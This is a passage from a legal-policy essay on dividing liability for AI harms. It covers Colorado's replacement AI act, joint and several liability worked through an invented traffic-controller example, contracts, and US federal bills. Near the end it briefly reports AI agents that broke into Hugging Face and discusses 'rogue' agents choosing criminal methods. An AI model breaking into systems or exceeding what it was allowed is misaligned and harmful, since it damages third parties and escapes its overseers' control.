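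The case against a defence is that firms may learn to complete the form instead of preventing the harm. If a hospital had completed Colorado's assessment for the spending algorithm before 2019, it would have written that the purpose was to find the patients with the greatest needs, that the software predicted costs accurately, and that it knew of no discrimination, since race was not an input. These answers would have been honest, and the law would have required only what the hospital reasonably knew or could obtain. An alert reader might have noticed that the purpose was need while the metric was cost, but the form did not require anyone to compare them. The annual review would have missed the flaw if the hospital had compared only the scores of Black and white patients, but could have caught it if the hospital had compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

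Employment law offers some evidence that courts can mistake procedures for results. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined US federal rulings on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures.

Compulsory assessments also do little without enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but the law leaves employers so much discretion over whether it covers them that outsiders can't tell. In *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*,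 from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, policy analyst Grace Gedye called the 2024 bill a step in the right direction but thought it would need aggressive enforcement "to deter bad faith interpretations".

Writing the documents is also getting cheaper. Petterson cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which almost half of the respondents whose organisations regularly used AI said it had lowered costs in their risk, legal and compliance departments. If software can draft a plausible assessment in minutes, a court can infer very little about a firm's diligence from the fact that it has one.

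Treating due diligence as evidence seems better than either extreme. It gives the developer a reason to run the extra test and still gives credit for honest work. A court should give most weight to what the developer did with its findings. If the developer measured emissions by district, found the rise in South and changed the objective, it has a strong case even with little paperwork, while a long report that never mentions districts should count for almost nothing.

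### Whether liability alone is enough

*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Goodwin, argues that many firms will do the assessments even though Colorado has repealed the requirement. People can still sue under anti-discrimination law, and under the new law developers and deployers are liable according to their own fault and can't shift the cost to each other by contract. Each will therefore want proof that it took care. Deployers that must explain a decision to a consumer will also need to understand their systems. Goodwin advises companies on these matters and so benefits if they keep doing assessments, but its reasoning is sound where lawsuits are likely.

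Harms often don't lead to a successful claim. In the example of the form, the test saved the developer money because the residents always sued. If fewer than one harm in 30 led to a successful claim, the developer's expected damages would fall below €20,000, and it would save money by skipping the test. Liability gives firms the least reason to look for harms that victims can't see, and victims often can't see the harms from a bad proxy. The patients whom the spending algorithm ranked too low, for example, would almost never have sued.

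The new notices may help a little. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a deployer will have to describe the decision and the part that automated technology played in it. A patient denied extra care by a hospital might receive such a notice. But Davis Polk points out that deployers no longer have to give the principal reasons for a decision, as the 2024 law would have required. The patient could learn that software had scored her without learning that it had predicted her costs. Where commercially reasonable, she could also ask for review by somebody who doesn't simply defer to the software, though human review did little to correct the spending algorithm.

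A smaller change in wording may matter more. The 2024 law required developers to tell deployers about a system's "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations, including risks of discrimination, but the Colorado General Assembly's replacement requires them to disclose only known ones. A developer that never compares results across groups will know of nothing to disclose, so the law again rewards firms for not checking. A negligence claim can counter this, because it depends on what the developer ought to have known, but only if somebody discovers the harm and sues.

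## How the loss is divided among those who are liable

Suppose South's residents do discover the harm, sue the developer, the operating company and the city government, and win against all three. This assumes that immunity doesn't protect the city. The developer is liable for its designers because they are its employees. The court still has to decide how much each defendant pays, which matters most when one of them has no money.

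### Two rules and a bankrupt company

The court assigns 50% of the fault to the operating company, because it saw South's readings rise and told nobody. It assigns 30% to the developer, whose simulator could have revealed the problem before launch, and 20% to the city, which asked for lower emissions without mentioning districts. On a loss of €2 million, their shares are €1 million, €600,000 and €400,000, but the operating company is insolvent and can pay nothing.

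Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. The residents collect €600,000 from the developer and €400,000 from the city, and do not recover the other €1 million.

Under *joint and several liability*, the residents can collect the full €2 million from either the developer or the city. Whoever pays can then claim money back from the other, which lawyers call *contribution*. Because the operating company has nothing, the developer and the city split its €1 million share 30 to 20, in proportion to their own fault, so the developer pays another €600,000 and the city another €400,000.

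| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | €600,000 | €1.2 million |
| Operating company | 50% | €0 | €0 |
| City | 20% | €400,000 | €800,000 |
| Loss left with residents | – | €1 million | €0 |

Some legal systems don't split the missing share. If the residents collected everything from the city, the city could recover only the developer's own €600,000 and would end up paying €1.4 million. If they collected everything from the developer instead, the city would end up paying €400,000, which is €1 million less.

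If the operating company were solvent, each of the three defendants would end up paying its own share under either rule. The rules differ only in who bears the risk that a defendant is bankrupt, has disappeared or can't be sued. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts this risk on the liable companies by making their liability joint and several.

Many US states mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. This would not help South, since no solvent defendant is near that threshold. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. If €1.2 million of South's loss were economic, the residents would recover all of that and half of the remaining €800,000, for a total of €1.6 million.

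### Which rule is fairer

The usual argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the bankrupt company's share, and it should not be the residents, who are the only ones who did nothing wrong. The developer and the city can fairly object to paying for someone else's fault, but the residents have a stronger objection to bearing that loss themselves.

The percentages compare the defendants' conduct and don't measure how much of the harm each one caused. A court can put 20% of the fault on the city even though the city could have prevented the whole loss by making a better request. The developer could also have prevented all of it by setting a better objective.

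But joint and several liability can make a party pay far more than its conduct seems to deserve. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was driving a miniature car at a Disney attraction when her fiancé rammed her car from behind. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since largely abandoned the rule.

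The Disney case is a good argument for an exception when a defendant's fault is trivial. It is a weaker argument for one in the invented city, where each defendant made a serious mistake and the residents made none.

Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame whoever can't pay. The operating company's managers may not come to court to defend it. If the developer and the city persuaded the court to raise the company's share of the fault from 50% to 70%, the residents would collect €600,000 instead of €1 million. Under joint and several liability, they would still collect everything. The same problem would arise if a court let jurors assign a share to the AI system, as many of the mock jurors wanted to.

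If South's residents fund half of the city's share through their taxes, they are €800,000 better off under several liability and €1.6 million better off under joint and several liability. Neither amount covers their full loss.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Besides fairness between the parties, the law should consider which of them is the *cheapest cost avoider*, the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the damage, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

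In the invented city, the cheapest avoider before the launch was probably the developer, which could have spent €5,000 to look at its simulator's figures for each district. After the launch it was the operating company, which could have proposed returning to the old signal timings.

The city could have avoided the harm simply by adding a line about districts to its request, but only if an official had known that a traffic controller can cut emissions by moving them elsewhere. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, deals with this difficulty by asking who is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. For a misspecified objective, this will usually be the developer, which knows what the system optimises. It can also correct the objective for all its customers at once, while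 100 cities would each have to discover the problem themselves.

Dividing the loss by fault can weaken the developer's reason to take care. In the earlier example, a €200,000 precaution would eliminate a 30% chance of the €2 million loss. If the developer expects the other two parties to be careless as well, and so expects to bear only 30% of the fault, the precaution would save it an expected €180,000, which is less than the precaution costs.

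| Rule | What the developer pays if the harm occurs | Expected payment without the precaution | Does the €200,000 precaution save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €600,000 | €180,000 | No |
| Joint and several, everyone solvent | €600,000 | €180,000 | No |
| Joint and several, operating company insolvent | €1.2 million | €360,000 | Yes |
| Developer alone is liable | €2 million | €600,000 | Yes |

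The developer skips a worthwhile precaution because it expects others to share the loss. If it expected them to be careful, it would take the precaution, since otherwise it would be the only party at fault and would bear the whole €2 million.

Making the developer pay for everything would solve that problem, but the operating company would then lose its financial reason to report South's readings. Some harms appear only in those readings. When two parties can catch different mistakes, both need to bear some of the loss.

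Joint and several liability also affects whom firms do business with. A developer that may have to cover the operating company's share has a reason to check that company's finances and require it to buy insurance. Under several liability the developer has less reason to do so, and a large firm could run risky systems through a small subsidiary that would go bankrupt if anything went wrong. But a developer that fears paying for its customers' mistakes may also refuse to sell to small companies, including careful ones. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz compared the rules mathematically in *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990) and found that neither always gives better incentives when defendants may be unable to pay.

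For harms like South's, joint and several liability seems the better default. The residents could not choose the operating company, check its accounts or make it buy insurance. The developer and the city could have done at least some of these things.

### Colorado's division by relative fault

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, the 2026 act that replaced the state's earlier AI law, divides the loss by fault. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

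The act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about individuals in seven areas: education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Its liability rules apply to lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. The act covers software like the health-spending algorithm, but not the traffic controller, which makes no decisions about particular people. Colorado hospitals are exempt from most of the act's duties to notify patients, but not from its section on liability.

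Under that section, a court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault for the violation". The act contains no method for measuring relative fault, which may be difficult in cases about discriminatory effects because they don't depend on carelessness or intent. A court could ask who chose the objective, who could have compared results across groups, or who ignored a warning, and the answers may be different companies.

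The act also adds no joint and several liability to what existing law allows. Since 1986, Colorado has generally made each defendant in an ordinary injury case pay only its own share, unless the defendants deliberately acted together. If courts treat discrimination claims in the same way, a rejected job applicant will bear the developer's share of the loss when a small software developer goes bankrupt. Suppose she wins $100,000, and the court puts 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the employer. She would collect only the employer's $60,000.

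A company can't defend itself by showing that it complied with Colorado's AI act, or that software took part in the decision. The act gives nobody a new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

### When the intended use contains the mistake

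A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This protection is reasonable when a customer does something strange with the system. If a bank bought a tool for targeting advertisements and used it to refuse mortgages, the bank would be mostly at fault.

When an AI system has a misspecified objective, the customer usually still uses it exactly as the developer intended. Because the act's test concerns the use rather than the harm, a developer can't escape liability merely by saying that it never meant to disadvantage anyone.

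A firm could still argue about what "use" means. The makers of the health-spending algorithm sold it to find patients for extra care, but it predicted costs. If "use" means the customer's purpose, hospitals used the algorithm as intended, but if it means the technical function, the makers could reply that they supplied an accurate cost predictor and the hospitals mistook it for a measure of need.

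The wording of the act favours the hospitals. Its list of verbs is joined by "or", so marketing a system for a purpose should be enough, even if the manual describes a narrower one. A developer that claims in its brochure that a system finds the sickest patients could not rely on a technical appendix that mentions only costs.

Suppose, however, that the brochure and manual both say that the software predicts costs and should not be used to measure need. Hospitals buy it to measure need anyway, and the developer knows this. The developer then has a much better chance of avoiding liability, although a court might infer from its customer list what it really intended.

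Arnold & Porter advise developers to document intended and inappropriate uses, because these records will be critical to their defence. If the documentation is honest, hospitals will learn what the software predicts. But a developer may write a warning instead of changing what the software predicts. The developer could have retrained the algorithm to predict illness, while a hospital that read the warning could only have declined to use the software. A court that wants whoever could most easily have prevented the harm to pay should therefore be slow to accept a warning as a defence when the developer could easily have fixed the flaw.

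### The federal challenge to Colorado

The act may not survive in its present form. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC thinks Colorado's liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, and that altering them may break the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, which lawyers call *pre-emption*.

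The FTC took comments on its proposal until 31 July. A policy statement can't by itself cancel a state law, so a court would have to agree that the two conflict. Separately, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law could delay the new one.

The FTC's argument is strongest when a developer secretly changes correct answers to make groups look more equal, and much weaker when the objective is wrong. The health-spending algorithm predicted costs accurately. Training it to predict illness instead would have changed what it predicted without making its predictions dishonest. A rule that protected "accuracy" regardless of what a system is supposed to measure would protect some of the worst proxies.

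### Contracts between developers and deployers

Before anyone sues, companies try to decide by contract who will pay. An *indemnity clause* is a promise by one party to cover the other's liability. A *liability cap* limits what one party can claim from the other, often to a sum based on the fees under the contract.

These clauses don't bind South's residents, who never signed them. Companies could once avoid liability to people they had no contract with. That changed in the US with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court held a carmaker responsible for a defective wheel, even though the injured driver had bought his car from a dealer rather than from the company. The clauses can still change who bears the cost after any residents with valid claims have been paid.

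Suppose the residents collect the full €2 million from the city under joint and several liability. The city would normally recover €1.2 million from the developer. But if the city's contract with the developer caps all the city's claims at €100,000, the city may recover only that and bear the other €1.9 million. The cap doesn't reduce the residents' compensation, but as taxpayers they help cover the city's larger share.

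An indemnity from the operating company protects the developer only as far as that company can pay. If the company is bankrupt, the developer still pays its €1.2 million and may recover little or none of it.

There are good reasons to let companies agree between themselves how to divide the loss. They know their own costs better than a court does, and an operating company that can insure itself cheaply might accept more risk in return for a lower price. When both sides understand the system, they should agree to leave each risk with whoever can control it at the lowest cost, because this leaves more money to share between them.

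That reasoning fails if one side doesn't understand the risk or can't refuse the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supports a model law on strict liability on the grounds that leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto small companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. The institute doesn't show how common these terms are, but a developer with a full indemnity from a solvent customer can save money by testing less, even when the developer could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

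Colorado's act voids contract clauses that would let a developer or deployer escape damages for its own part in discrimination. But a developer that has met its disclosure duties can still be indemnified when a customer uses the system in an unintended way, and both sides can buy insurance. The act does not restrict other commercial terms, so a developer can raise its price to cover the risk. It also forbids terms that have the "effect" of an indemnity, and courts may have to decide whether a very low liability cap is one of them.

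The Future of Life Institute's second model law (2026), on product liability, would void only contracts that move a leading developer's liability onto others. It would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with each party's final share based on its contribution to the harm. This would protect victims when a defendant is bankrupt, which Colorado's act does not do.

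### Lawsuits instead of new rules

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, senior US officials argued that the threat of lawsuits would make AI companies careful without new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused AI companies of wanting a "liability shield" from the government and said they would not get one. He called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

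A federal policy framework from earlier in the year had been more protective of developers. As The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions can be reconciled, because no third party has misused the tool when an agent breaks into a company without being asked. They are harder to apply when a user gives an agent a vague goal, such as making money quickly, and the agent chooses a criminal method.

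On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland also reports doubts about whether existing law can do what the administration expects. There are few precedents on how careful developers have to be, and Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

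The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, and a developer whose agent acts unexpectedly may not have intended the act. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful about the civil courts. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

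If the administration wants lawsuits to replace rules, it needs liability law that lets companies know in advance what they will have to pay for. At present a developer can't easily predict whether a court will hold it liable, let alone for what share of the loss. This uncertainty may make some companies more careful, but it also gives every company a reason to hope that another will pay.

### Proposals in Congress

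Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to divide responsibility by role. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and both would face criminal penalties for hacking. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September. On 1 October Roll Call described it as upcoming, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

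Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so the bill would rarely cover an honest mistake in setting an objective. The bill would apply more clearly to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July than to the choice of a test score as the objective.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by their AI agents. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which has no contract with the developer and can't see how it ran its tests. The bill would do less to make deployers careful, unless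 developers could recover part of the damages from them.

An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act, deals directly with insolvency. The bill, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against developers in federal court. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. This puts the cost first on the developer, which can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and gives some victims a second source of money if the developer is insolvent. But it could also let a deployer that had behaved badly leave the case simply because the developer could pay.

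Other drafts rely on a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, drafted in March 2026, would place that duty on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Another draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, this second draft might replace Colorado's act before any court had applied it.

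| Proposal | Who would pay | Would reasonable care protect them? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administration's approach | Whoever existing law makes liable | Depends on the claim | Policy, without a new statute |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers for reckless design, users for reckless deployment | Yes | Announced 29 September; reports differ on whether it had been introduced by 1 October |
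| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | No | Discussion draft, 7 October |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers first, deployers in some cases | Depends on the claim | Proposed in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Yes | Discussion draft, March |

AI companies have made proposals too. Sam Altman has so far only suggested liability rules for models that can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic put forward a safety bill in October, which sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). A threshold like this may suit rules about the most dangerous models, but South's €2 million loss would be far below it. So would the losses of nearly everyone harmed by a hiring tool or a risk score, since each person loses relatively little and the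 victims are hard to count.

Most of the debate in Washington is about agents that hack, because those agents frightened people in 2026. The AI LEAD Act is the proposal most likely to cover a system like the traffic controller, since its definition of AI includes software that only helps to make decisions.

These bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and none is likely to become law by then. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and plan new legislation on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They had not named a specific bill by 10 November, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass. Colorado's act is due to take effect two days before the new Congress meets.
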